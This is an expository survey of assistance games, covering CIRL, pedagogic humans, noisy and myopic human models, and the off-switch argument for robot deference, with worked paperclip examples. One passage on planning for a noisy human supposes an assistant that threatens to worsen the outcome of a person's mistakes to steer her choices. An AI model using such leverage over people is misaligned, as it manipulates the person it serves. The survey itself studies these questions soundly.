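# Assistance games with boundedly rational humans: which results hold and which fail

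## Assistance games and what their main results assume about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine who work towards the same goal when only the person knows what the goal is. The literature calls the two players the human and the robot. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does best by finding out what the human wants and helping her to get it. Researchers in AI safety and human–robot interaction use the model to study how a machine could serve wishes that nobody has written down for it. The best-known results are that the human has reason to teach, the robot has reason to read her actions as teaching, and a robot that is unsure of the goal has reason to let her overrule it. Most of the original proofs assume that the human chooses optimally. But real people choose noisily, look only a little way ahead, misjudge what the machine has understood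 and fall back on habit, and it is not obvious which results depend on the human being optimal.

The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. IRL algorithms need an assumption about the demonstrator, usually that she acts optimally, or nearly so, as if nobody were learning from her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using IRL to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that learns from watching someone that she wants coffee in the morning could end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by defining the robot's objective as her reward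 and letting it learn what her reward is. The second problem is more fundamental. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach coffee-making, because an efficient demonstration never includes the cupboard with the spare supplies or what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate. Standard IRL does not model a person who goes out of her way to show these things.

### The game in full

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, the original form of the assistance game in this sense, by six ingredients:

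- S, the set of states of the world, which both players can see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions.
- Θ and R, the possible reward parameters and the reward function. A single parameter θ (theta) fixes what the human wants, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward that both players earn when she wants it.
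- P₀, the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come. Both players know it.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a random draw of θ from P₀, which the human sees and the robot does not. θ then stays fixed. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's action. A policy is a player's complete rule for acting, which can depend on everything that player has seen so far. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ, which starts as P₀ and which the robot updates by Bayes' rule as the human acts. Later papers vary the order of moves. For example, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the robot responds. That paper still assumes that both players know P₀, which lets the human work out the robot's current belief.

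A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a fixed policy of the other player. The joint optimum is the pair of policies that earns the most reward of any pair. A literal human pursues her goal as if no robot were learning from her. A literal robot assumes she is doing this when it interprets her actions, so it is an ordinary IRL learner. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to show the robot what her goal is. A pragmatic robot assumes the human is pedagogic when it interprets her actions.

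An earlier version of the model is the hidden-goal Markov decision process of Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. It too has states, actions for both parties, a transition rule, a reward and a goal that the assistant cannot see, but its definition also includes the person's policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense". Fern and colleagues treat her as part of the environment, so the assistant can learn from what she does, but she cannot adapt to the fact that it is learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player, which allows her to teach the assistant. They therefore also had to specify how she chooses her policy, and they assumed that she picks the best one.

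### Paperclips and staples

The smallest worked example comes from the 2016 paper. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She acts once and can make (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. Then the robot acts once, on its own, and can make (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0).

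Suppose first that she is literal. She makes two staples when θ is below ½ and two paperclips when it is above, and she has no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly ½. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with nothing more to learn should act as though θ equalled the mean of its belief. After seeing two staples, the robot's belief is uniform between 0 and ½, with mean ¼. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 in expectation, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips 22.5. Two paperclips lead by the same reasoning to ninety more. One of each puts the mean at ½, where the even mix is worth 50 and either specialised batch 45. The robot's best response gives the human a choice among three totals:

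| Human makes | Robot replies | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | (0, 92) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | (51, 51) | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | (92, 0) | 92θ |

The literal human ends up in the top or bottom row, so the pair earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. When θ is uniform, the larger of the two averages ¾, so the pair earns 92 × ¾ = 69.0 on average.

If she takes the robot's reply into account, her best choice changes when θ is near 0.5. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. Making one of each gives up 0.02 on her own output but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50. More generally, the middle row beats the top row when 51 > 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ > 41/92 (about 0.446), and it beats the bottom row when θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those thresholds she should make one of each. The robot's replies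 are still its best ones against this new policy, and the pair is the joint optimum.

Between the two thresholds, the joint optimum earns 51 instead of the literal pair's reward. The difference is zero at both thresholds and rises in a straight line to 51 − 46 = 5 at θ = ½, forming a triangle with base 10/92 and height 5. The triangle's area is 25/92, so the joint optimum earns 69 + 25/92, or about 69.27.

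Teaching raises the pair's earnings by only 0.4 per cent, but that is nearly all the improvement available. A robot that could see θ directly would make the even mix for θ between 4/9 and 5/9, and the pair would earn 69 + 5/18, about 69.28. Teaching achieves 45/46 of the gain from full information. The robot follows the same rule with or without teaching, so the entire gain comes from the change in the human's behaviour.

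She can also teach too much. If she makes one of each across the whole middle third of the range, a policy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to illustrate belief updating, the pair earns 92 × 5/9 + 51 × 1/3, about 68.11, which is less than the literal pair earns. The two pairs earn the same when her middle band is exactly twice the optimal width. Teaching helps here only if she has a fair idea of how the robot will respond and how much reward she gives up by teaching.

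Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove that expert demonstration is in general not the human's best response. In some games, if the robot responds best to a human who demonstrates expertly, her best response to that robot is to stop demonstrating expertly. The proof doesn't rule out other games in which the expert's action also teaches the robot best. The proof assumes that the human knows how the robot will respond to each action she might take, and that she chooses optimally given that knowledge.

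They also measured the incentive in a larger setting, where the human steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the game and an IRL robot then carries on alone from a random position. The measure was regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knows θ. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the averages over 500 randomly drawn rewards. Instructive demonstrations cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features in the reward, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. An algorithm played the human in every run, so the experiment shows that instructive demonstrations reduce regret, but it doesn't show that people give them. The 2016 paper nonetheless uses it to predict that experienced users will shape their demonstrations so that the robot learns quickly.

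### Planning for both players at once

When several agents each hold private information, each must in general keep track of what the others believe, including what they believe about its own beliefs, and the known algorithms for finding the joint optimum take doubly exponential time. Assistance games avoid most of this difficulty because the only private information is θ, which the human sees once at the start.

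The proof introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule that lists an action for each possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from what she did. Any pair of policies can arise from some coordinator, and either player can carry out a coordinator's plan by simulating it. The two-player game therefore becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent with a hidden state. This POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The best action in a POMDP depends only on the planner's current belief, and the coordinator's belief is the same as the robot's. The robot's belief is therefore a sufficient statistic, and there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action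 depends only on the state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on those two and θ.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2016 paper for an optimal human policy that depends only on the state and θ, but the corollary in that paper also includes the robot's belief. A human teaching the robot needs to consider that belief, because whether a hint is worth giving depends on what the learner already thinks.

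The reduction simplifies the problem, but the coordinator still has to choose among |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| combinations of a decision rule and a robot action. In the paperclips game with θ rounded to ten values, there are 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 combinations. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed the exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a method that also accommodates some suboptimal humans. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) still describe exact solutions as intractable in general.

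Of the main results, this one makes the strongest assumptions about the human. She must follow her half of a plan that the two players agreed on before she saw θ, keep track of the robot's belief throughout, and make no mistakes. Malik and colleagues point out that the robot's half of the plan is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the reduction assumes someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the reduction may help in training people to be better teachers.

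Even perfectly rational players can miss the joint optimum, since Hadfield-Menell proves in his dissertation that two policies can be best responses to each other and still fall short of it. Suppose the human demonstrates on ground without lava, and the robot must later decide whether to enter a region that contains it. She is as likely to favour lava as to dislike it, and two routes through the demonstration ground are equally good. If she picks a route at random and the robot guesses her preference, neither can do better by changing policy alone. They would do better if she took the left route to signal that lava is fine and the right route to signal that the robot should avoid it. The reverse code would work equally well, but if the human used one code and the robot the other, the robot would get her preference wrong every time. Reaching the joint optimum therefore also requires a shared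 convention, which the players may lack even if each chooses optimally.

The best joint policies are still useful as a benchmark. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies players who meet repeatedly and have to learn to work together, and measures how far their total reward falls short of what the best joint policies in hindsight would have earned.

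### Reading, deferring and helping early

If the human teaches, a robot that expects teaching should learn more from her. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a simulated kitchen, where the robot had to help the human cook a recipe without being told which one she had in mind. When there were four possible recipes and the human was perfectly rational, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot always cooked the right dish, while the literal pair did so 71 per cent of the time. When her choices were moderately noisy, the success rates fell to 97 and 46 per cent respectively.

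A simpler case with two recipes shows where the advantage comes from. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to change its mind. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added spinach by now to make that clear, so it concludes that she wants soup. Her actions are the same in both cases. The inference is sound only if she would have added spinach had she wanted salad, and a distracted cook might not have. The percentages compare pairs in which both the human and the robot differ, so they don't show how well a pragmatic robot does with a human who is not teaching.

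The argument for deference instead starts from the robot's uncertainty about how to value outcomes. Hadfield-Menell shows in the dissertation that this uncertainty gives the robot an incentive to seek the human's supervision. In the off-switch game, the standard illustration, the robot lets the human switch it off because her decision carries information about θ that the robot lacks. She doesn't need to teach the robot for this to work, but her decision must track her reward, and the simplest version of the argument assumes she always decides correctly. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

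In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue that assistance can beat learning the reward first and acting on it later. Learning first and acting later is one of the policies open to an assistant, so the best assistant earns at least as much with the same human. It earns more whenever some useful work does not depend on the missing information, or when the robot can put off a question until the answer matters. Assistance has no such advantage in the paperclips game, because the robot never sees the human again once its own turn begins. There are many chances to benefit when building houses in the video game Minecraft, where Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant. The assistant can dig the foundation while it knows little about the house, build the walls too high, and lower them all after the human breaks a single block.

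Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with showing that, once the human's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response means solving a single-agent POMDP, whether or not that policy is optimal. This treats the human as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did. The solution is guaranteed to be a best response only if the robot plans against the human's actual policy.

In simulation, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained this way built 26 per cent of each house and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent and cut the actions only to 241. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and the second 1.7. This is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved well enough to be useful. It is only indirect evidence on how they compare with reward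 learning, because the imitating assistant never estimated a reward.

### Three questions about the human

"Boundedly rational" covers several failings, and readers can easily mistake an argument about one for an argument about another. It helps to ask separately whether the human acts optimally, whether the robot knows how she errs, and whether she knows what she wants.

Evidence from Minecraft fairly clearly contradicts the assumption that humans act optimally. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two simulated builders to maximise reward. These finished 79 and 82 per cent of a house in three minutes, while the human subjects finished 25 per cent. The simulated builders also predicted the subjects' next actions much less accurately than models that imitated recorded play.

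Whether the robot knows how the human errs can matter far more than the errors themselves. In the paperclips game, a perverse human would always make two of the item she values *less*. If the robot knows this, her action identifies the better item as reliably as a literal human's would, and the robot's output is still worth 67.5. Her own output falls from 1.5 to 0.5 on average, so the pair earns 68.0 instead of the literal pair's 69.0. If the robot takes her for a literal human, it makes ninety more of the wrong item and the pair earns 92 × ¼ = 23. Her perversity lowers the total by 1 point, and the robot's mistake about her lowers it by another 45. No real person behaves this way, but in general the loss from a human's errors is separate from the loss from the robot misunderstanding her. Even an optimal teacher can do badly if the robot interprets her lessons as something else.

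The set-up of an assistance game assumes that the human knows what she wants, since she sees θ before play begins. Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that in an assistance game, "we assume that the person has knowledge about their goal". *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its human is like someone in front of a row of slot machines who has to try them to find out which she likes, and a robot helps her as she learns. Even if she chooses as well as anyone could with what she knows, her early choices will still be a poor guide to her reward.

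Four models formalize a human who knows θ but chooses suboptimally. A quantal-response (or Boltzmann) human picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. The rationality parameter β ranges from zero (random choice) to infinity (optimal choice). A myopic human weighs only immediate or near-term reward. A level-k human reasons only k steps about what the other player thinks. A prior-anchored human starts from a default or habit and departs from it only as far as the gain justifies the effort.

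## Humans who choose noisily

The commonest replacement for the optimal human is one who makes mistakes, but makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. A quantal-response human who attaches a value Q(a) to each of her possible actions picks action a with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum runs over everything she could do. Only differences in value matter. Between two options, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × difference).

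Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger, and erred mostly when the two were close. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option in proportion to its strength. Applied directly to payoffs, Luce's rule breaks down when a payoff is negative, and its predictions change if every payoff rises by the same amount. Replacing each payoff with its exponential fixes both problems. The resulting formula also exactly describes a human who sees each option's value with a random error and picks whichever looks best, if the errors are independent and follow the same extreme-value distribution, with a spread proportional to 1/β.

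McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought the rule into game theory. Each player responds noisily to expected payoffs and assumes that the others do too. In equilibrium, players' expectations match the probabilities with which the others actually choose each action. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extended this to games with several moves. One of its tests was the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass it on. People pass far more often than standard theory predicts. Economists had explained this as altruism, but the noisy model accounts for it without assuming altruism. This matters for a robot that infers people's wishes from their behaviour, because a move that looks generous may be a mistake.

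Three economists objected in 2008 that the equilibrium model can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues reply that it can do so only if the errors may differ systematically between options. With independent, identically distributed errors, the better of two options is always chosen at least half the time. They concede that a β fitted to one experiment need not predict behaviour in another. One reason is that β multiplies the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show this in *Human irrationality*, using a small grid with two prizes. With β fixed at 100, the simulated human behaves closer to optimally when each prize is worth 4 than when each is worth 1.

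### Noise in the paperclips game

The paperclips game shows how much noise a robot can tolerate. Suppose the human is literal and responds noisily to the value of her own output. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, one paperclip and one staple are worth 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − θ). When β is small, exp(βQ) is close to 1 + βQ, so her chance of making two paperclips is close to (1 + β(2θ − 1))/3. The robot starts with every θ equally likely, so after seeing two paperclips its belief has density 1 + β(2θ − 1) and mean ½ + β/6.

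The robot can now make ninety paperclips, worth 90 times the mean, or fifty of each, worth 50. Ninety paperclips are better only if the mean exceeds 5/9, which requires β/6 > 1/18, or β > 1/3. (Without the approximation, the threshold is about 0.34.) Below the threshold, the robot should ignore what she made and produce fifty of each. Choices at β = 1/3 are very erratic, since even a person who cares only about paperclips makes two staples 23 per cent of the time.

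When β is above the threshold of 0.34, the robot should reply exactly as it would to an optimal human. Its output is then worth 55.6 on average at β = 1 and 64.0 at β = 3, compared with 67.5 when the human never errs. The robot doesn't need to know β precisely, only whether it is above 0.34.

A robot that assumes she is optimal does worst when β = 0. She then makes each of her three batches a third of the time, whatever she wants, so her choice carries no information. Two times in three, the robot responds with ninety of a single item, which are worth 45 on average. The other third of the time, it makes the even mix, worth 50. Its average is (45 + 45 + 50)/3, or about 46.7, compared with 50 for a robot that ignores her.

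All of this assumes that her choices depend only on the value of her own output. If they depend instead on what the pair will earn together, the same β makes them much less noisy. Let θ be 0.7 and β be 1/3. Her own output is worth 1.4, 1 or 0.6, and she makes two paperclips 38 per cent of the time. If she also counts the robot's output, and the robot follows her lead, the three totals are 64.4, 51 and 27.6, and she makes two paperclips 99 per cent of the time. Averaged over θ, the pair then earns about 69.0, within 0.3 of the joint optimum.

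But the robot has to act on her choice. If it always makes fifty of each, her choice affects only her own output. The differences between her options shrink, she goes back to choosing almost at random, and ignoring her is the robot's best response. Together they earn about 51.1. At β = 1/3 both outcomes are stable, and the human has the same noise and the same goal in each.

### Planning for a noisy human

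When a human responds noisily to the team's payoff, her policy and the robot's best plan depend on each other, so the robot has no fixed human policy to plan around. This complication is specific to assistance games.

Malik and colleagues avoid this circularity by starting from the robot's plan. A conditional plan σ consists of the robot's next action, a^R, and a further plan v(a^H) for each action the human might take. In the paperclips game, the robot moves once, after the human, so a plan specifies one reply to each of the three batches she might choose. With three possible replies to each batch, there are 3³ = 27 plans.

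Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, as planning algorithms for POMDPs usually do. At each step it already has the value α of every later plan from every state s, where the state includes θ. For a candidate plan σ it first computes what each of her actions is worth:

Q_H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) α_v(a^H)(s′),

with the sum over next states s′. The human knows θ, so these are her own values, provided that she knows the plan. A choice rule π_H then turns the values into probabilities. It may be the quantal-response formula or any other rule that depends on the values alone. Finally, the algorithm averages over her actions to get the value of the plan:

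α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a^H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a^H, σ).

The algorithm repeats this for each earlier step, back to the start, where the robot picks the plan with the highest average value under its initial belief. For an optimal human, π_H puts all the probability on the largest value, so the last sum becomes a maximum. In the paperclips game, the middle step predicts a nearly deterministic human if the robot follows her lead and a nearly random one if it ignores her. The algorithm values these plans at 69.0 and 51.1, so it ranks following her lead higher.

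Fisac and colleagues had derived an update for a quantal-response human. The version by Malik and colleagues also allows other decision rules, and it is much faster than the original reduction because the planner no longer searches over everything the human might do for every possible θ. In the paperclips game, the planner considers only the robot's three actions instead of 177,147 combinations. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

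So the reduction to a planning problem for one agent requires the robot to know the human's choice rule, but it doesn't require her to be optimal. The robot must have the right β, in the right units. It must also know which values she responds to, since the same β gave 38 per cent in one case above and 99 per cent in the other. The human must predict the robot's replies correctly, because the algorithm computes her values from the robot's actual plan. If she expects the robot to be noisy too, her values depend on both its rationality parameter and her own, as Lazarski and Fisac point out.

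A known choice rule also doesn't supply the shared convention that was missing in the lava example. Fisac and colleagues note that a noisy human and her robot, too, may have more than one stable code to choose from.

Malik and colleagues prove that their update finds the optimal plan when the human is optimal, but the proof relies on her always taking the best action. With a noisy human, the algorithm can miss the plan that scores highest. Suppose that, whatever she wants, one of her actions leads to a reward of 10 and the other to 0, and that β is 0.2. She takes the worse action 12 per cent of the time, and the average reward is 8.8. If the robot's plan is to respond to the worse action in a way that lowers its reward to −5, she takes it only 5 per cent of the time, and the average rises to 9.3. In general, making an action worse raises the average whenever the action's reward is already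 more than 1/β below the average. A planning algorithm that discards every response for which a better one exists in all states will never consider threatening a bad response in this way. This probably doesn't matter in practice, because the threat works only if she believes it, and an assistant that carried it out would be deliberately making her mistakes worse.

### Simulated cooks

The harm from noisy choices depends heavily on whether the human is teaching. Malik and colleagues simulated their cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes, varying both the type of human and the type the robot had trained to expect. The entries give the percentage of games in which the pair made the right dish.

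| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, optimal | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, optimal | Robot expects literal, noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, optimal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.4 | 93.9 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96.1 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 75.2 | 91.4 |
| Literal, optimal | 74.3 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| Literal, noisy | 35.7 | 40.9 | 37.8 | 48.4 | 40.7 |

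Noise lowers the pedagogic human's score by 2.5 points on average and the literal human's by 29. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the human-robot pair more robust to the human's mistakes. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, though smaller differences in the table may be. For example, when the human is literal and optimal, no robot should outscore the one that expects exactly such a human, yet the robot that expects a teacher scores 4.5 points higher.

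The reason for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The two noisy humans respond to different values, one to what the pair will achieve given the robot's plan and the other to what she would achieve alone. Equal noise applied to different values can produce very different error rates, as in the paperclips game. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a teacher's mistakes do less harm or she makes fewer of them.

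The last robot column shows the risk of expecting too little of people. That robot assumes a noisy, literal human and performs best with one, but it fails a quarter of the time with a perfect teacher, while the other three robots never fail with that teacher.

A follow-up used ten human policies, each in a pedagogic and a literal version. Five were unbiased: an optimal human, quantal-response humans with β = 1 and β = 5, and two humans who choose the best action except when they act at random, which one does 10 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. The other five behaved in the same ways but were biased towards doing nothing, because the simulation gave them a reward of 0.25 each time they waited, compared with 1 for a finished dish. This bias would make a pedagogic human's waiting less clear as a signal. In a two-recipe version of the game, for example, a pedagogic human who wants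 a sandwich waits, since any ingredient she added might suggest soup. Malik and colleagues still found the same pattern: pairs with a pedagogic human did much better, and her errors and biases hurt them less.

These results come from simulated humans, and the paper's only real participants were 12 people in a pilot study. The results show that teaching would protect a noisy human, provided that noisy humans do teach.

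### When noise makes her easier to read

A robot can learn more by expecting some noise in the human's choices, even though noise has only done harm in the results so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in their grid world, varying only how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. The human gave instructive demonstrations throughout. Regret was lowest when the robot expected an intermediate amount of noise.

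The reason is that the robot can distinguish goals only if it expects them to produce different behaviour. If it expects random behaviour, it expects the same mixture of routes for every θ and learns nothing from the route it sees. If it expects perfect behaviour, it expects a single best route for each θ, but many values of θ share that route, so the robot cannot tell them apart. Between these extremes, goals that share a best route still differ in how attractive they make the second-best and third-best routes. The robot then expects a slightly different mixture for each goal, and a human who wants to teach can choose a route that fits her own θ better than it fits nearby values.

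Actual noise can help for a similar reason. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some decision problems with one state and two actions, an optimal human's policy reveals nothing about her reward, while a quantal-response human's policy reveals all of it. For example, suppose a person always prefers coffee to tea, by an unknown margin. If she chooses optimally, she always has coffee, and her choices don't reveal the margin. If she chooses noisily, she sometimes has tea, and more often when the margin is smaller, so an observer can infer the margin from how often she has tea.

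The proof concerns her whole policy, which a robot could learn only by watching many choices. In simulations on 20 small random problems, a human with β = 10 allowed better inference than an optimal one after 30 observed steps, and the advantage of noisy or biased humans grew with the amount of data. The robot also has to know β. In the coffee example, the frequency of tea depends only on β times the margin, so a robot that is unsure of β can't recover the margin.

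Learning how strongly the human prefers one drink to another would not change which one the robot should bring, so better inference does not improve the robot's help there. In the paperclips game, though, a little noise does raise the reward. The optimal literal human never shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent. If her choice of output is noisy, with β = 33, she makes one of each about 2 per cent of the time, nearly always when θ is close to ½ and the robot should make the even mix. Even counting the times when noise leads her to make the wrong specialised batch, the pair earns about 69.05, compared with 69.00 for the optimal literal human. This tiny gain is about a sixth of what deliberate teaching achieves, but it occurs even though she isn't trying to teach and her own choices are slightly worse.

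### Options that are nearly the same

The quantal-response rule's probabilities depend on how finely the options are divided, a flaw that no choice of β can fix. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) give the example of two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The rule gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right that barely differ from the first, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although the left route has not changed. This happens because, in the perceptual account behind the formula, the errors in judging each route are independent, so the three right-hand routes get three separate chances to look best. A person who misjudges one of them would presumably misjudge the others in the same way.

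Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction online with 77 people. Of those who saw one route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. The quantal-response rule therefore predicts that 23 per cent of a second group, who saw one route on the left and three on the right, would go left, but 41 per cent did.

Their repair divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included:

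P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where ξ is a route, R(ξ) is its reward and s measures how alike two routes are. Three nearly identical routes then share roughly the weight of one. The repaired rule predicts that 47.5 per cent of the second group would go left, and the data did not differ significantly from that. The second group had only 37 people, so the test could easily have missed an error of a few points.

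The flaw distorts how much a robot learns from each demonstration. The robot learns too little from a route with many close neighbours, because the quantal-response rule gives that route a low probability under every goal that would explain it, and too much from a route with few. This is hard to avoid with a robot arm, whose possible movements form a continuum that the robot can only sample. Bobu and colleagues collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided an arm carrying a coffee mug. They then repeated the inference with different samples of alternative movements to see how consistent the answers were, though consistent answers can still be wrong. When the robot learned from one demonstration and the samples were small, the repaired rule gave more consistent answers in two of the three tasks. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the ordinary rule was more consistent.

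The repair also depends on measuring similarity correctly. Two routes that look alike to the robot may differ in a feature that matters to the person, which makes them separate options. Bobu and colleagues removed two such features from the robot's model in simulation and found that the repaired rule still outperformed the ordinary one, but they caution that the ordinary rule could do better in the worst case.

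Planning has the same problem, because Malik and colleagues' update takes the list of human actions as given. Suppose the paperclips game counted "one paperclip, then one staple" and "one staple, then one paperclip" as separate actions. At β = 0, the predicted share of even batches would rise from a third to a half, with no change in the person. Lazarski and Fisac avoid this in their block-building game by merging block placements that differ only by a shift or turn of the whole structure into one action before they apply the rule. Merging is simpler than weighting by similarity, but it works only when the options are exactly equivalent for the task.

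## Humans who plan a short way ahead or are still learning what they want

A myopic human ignores some of the consequences of her choice, whereas a noisy human weighs all of them, but imprecisely. At least four kinds of human are called "myopic", and they ignore different things. In the table, r_t is the expected reward t steps from now, V is the expected value of everything after the current step, b is the robot's belief, and b′ is its belief after seeing the human act.

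| Kind of myopia | What she maximises |
|---|---|
| Immediate reward only | r₀ |
| Fixed look-ahead of n steps | r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r₀ + r₁/(1 + k) + r₂/(1 + 2k) + … |
| Ignoring her effect on the robot's belief | r₀ + γV(s′, b; θ) instead of r₀ + γV(s′, b′; θ) |

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses one notation for several of these. A reward t steps away gets a weight d(t), which is γᵗ under the usual exponential discounting and 1/(1 + kt) under hyperbolic discounting. With a fixed look-ahead of n steps, the weight is 1 up to step n and 0 afterwards. Maximising immediate reward is a look-ahead of zero steps. The literal human of the earlier sections, who ignores her effect on the robot's belief, may still plan years ahead.

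Exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person never reverses her ranking of two future rewards as they come closer. Skalse and Abate illustrate a reversal with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. If a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + kt, with k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Three kinds of discounter act differently here, even with the same reward function and the same k. A naive one doesn't foresee the reversal, so she joins and never exercises. A sophisticated one foresees it and doesn't join. A resolute one joins and exercises, as she originally planned.

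Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, express the difference between naive and sophisticated planning in one recursion. An action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from now, has the value

EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)],

where U is the undiscounted reward and a′ is the action she expects to take next. The naive planner expects to choose a′ as she would now, at delay d + 1. The sophisticated planner expects to choose it as she will when she gets there, at delay 0. Both then act by the quantal-response rule.

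### Myopia in the paperclips game

If the human in the paperclips game maximises immediate reward, she compares only the values of the three batches she could make herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an expert demonstrator in that game the same way, so the fully myopic human behaves exactly like the literal human here. She no longer chooses a batch to teach the robot what she values, but the robot's best reply to each batch is unchanged, so the pair loses only the 25/92 of a unit calculated earlier.

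Partial impatience does even less harm. If she gives the robot's output a tenth of its true weight, she still makes one of each when θ is between 5/11 and 6/11, and the pair keeps 97 per cent of the gain from teaching. At a hundredth of the true weight, the pair keeps 53 per cent. The robot makes so much more than she does that its output influences her choice even after a heavy discount.

The loss isn't always this small. In the grid world, the expert demonstrators planned ahead but ignored what the robot would learn, and regret was far higher than with instructive demonstrations. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else.

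A human who ignores the robot makes the robot's planning easier. Her policy depends only on the state and θ, so the robot can treat her as part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues define the human's policy this way in a Minecraft game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, too many for a coordinator to list an action for each. Short-sightedness alone doesn't simplify planning in this way, because a human who looks two steps ahead and counts on the robot's help at the next step still makes a choice that depends on the robot's plan.

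### Mistaking impatience for indifference

Myopia does more damage when the robot doesn't know about it. Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of x. The robot thinks x is equally likely to be 3 or 0.5, and it is actually 3. If the person looks only one step ahead, she takes the 1. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 2 also takes the 1, because she values a reward of 3 two steps away at 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6.

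A robot that assumes she is a far-sighted optimiser concludes that x is 0.5. When it later has to choose for her, it takes the 1, which leaves her with 2 less than if it had waited. A robot that knows she plans only a short way ahead learns nothing about x from her choice, because she would have taken the 1 whatever x was. It still expects x to be 1.75 on average, so it waits and gets her the 3.

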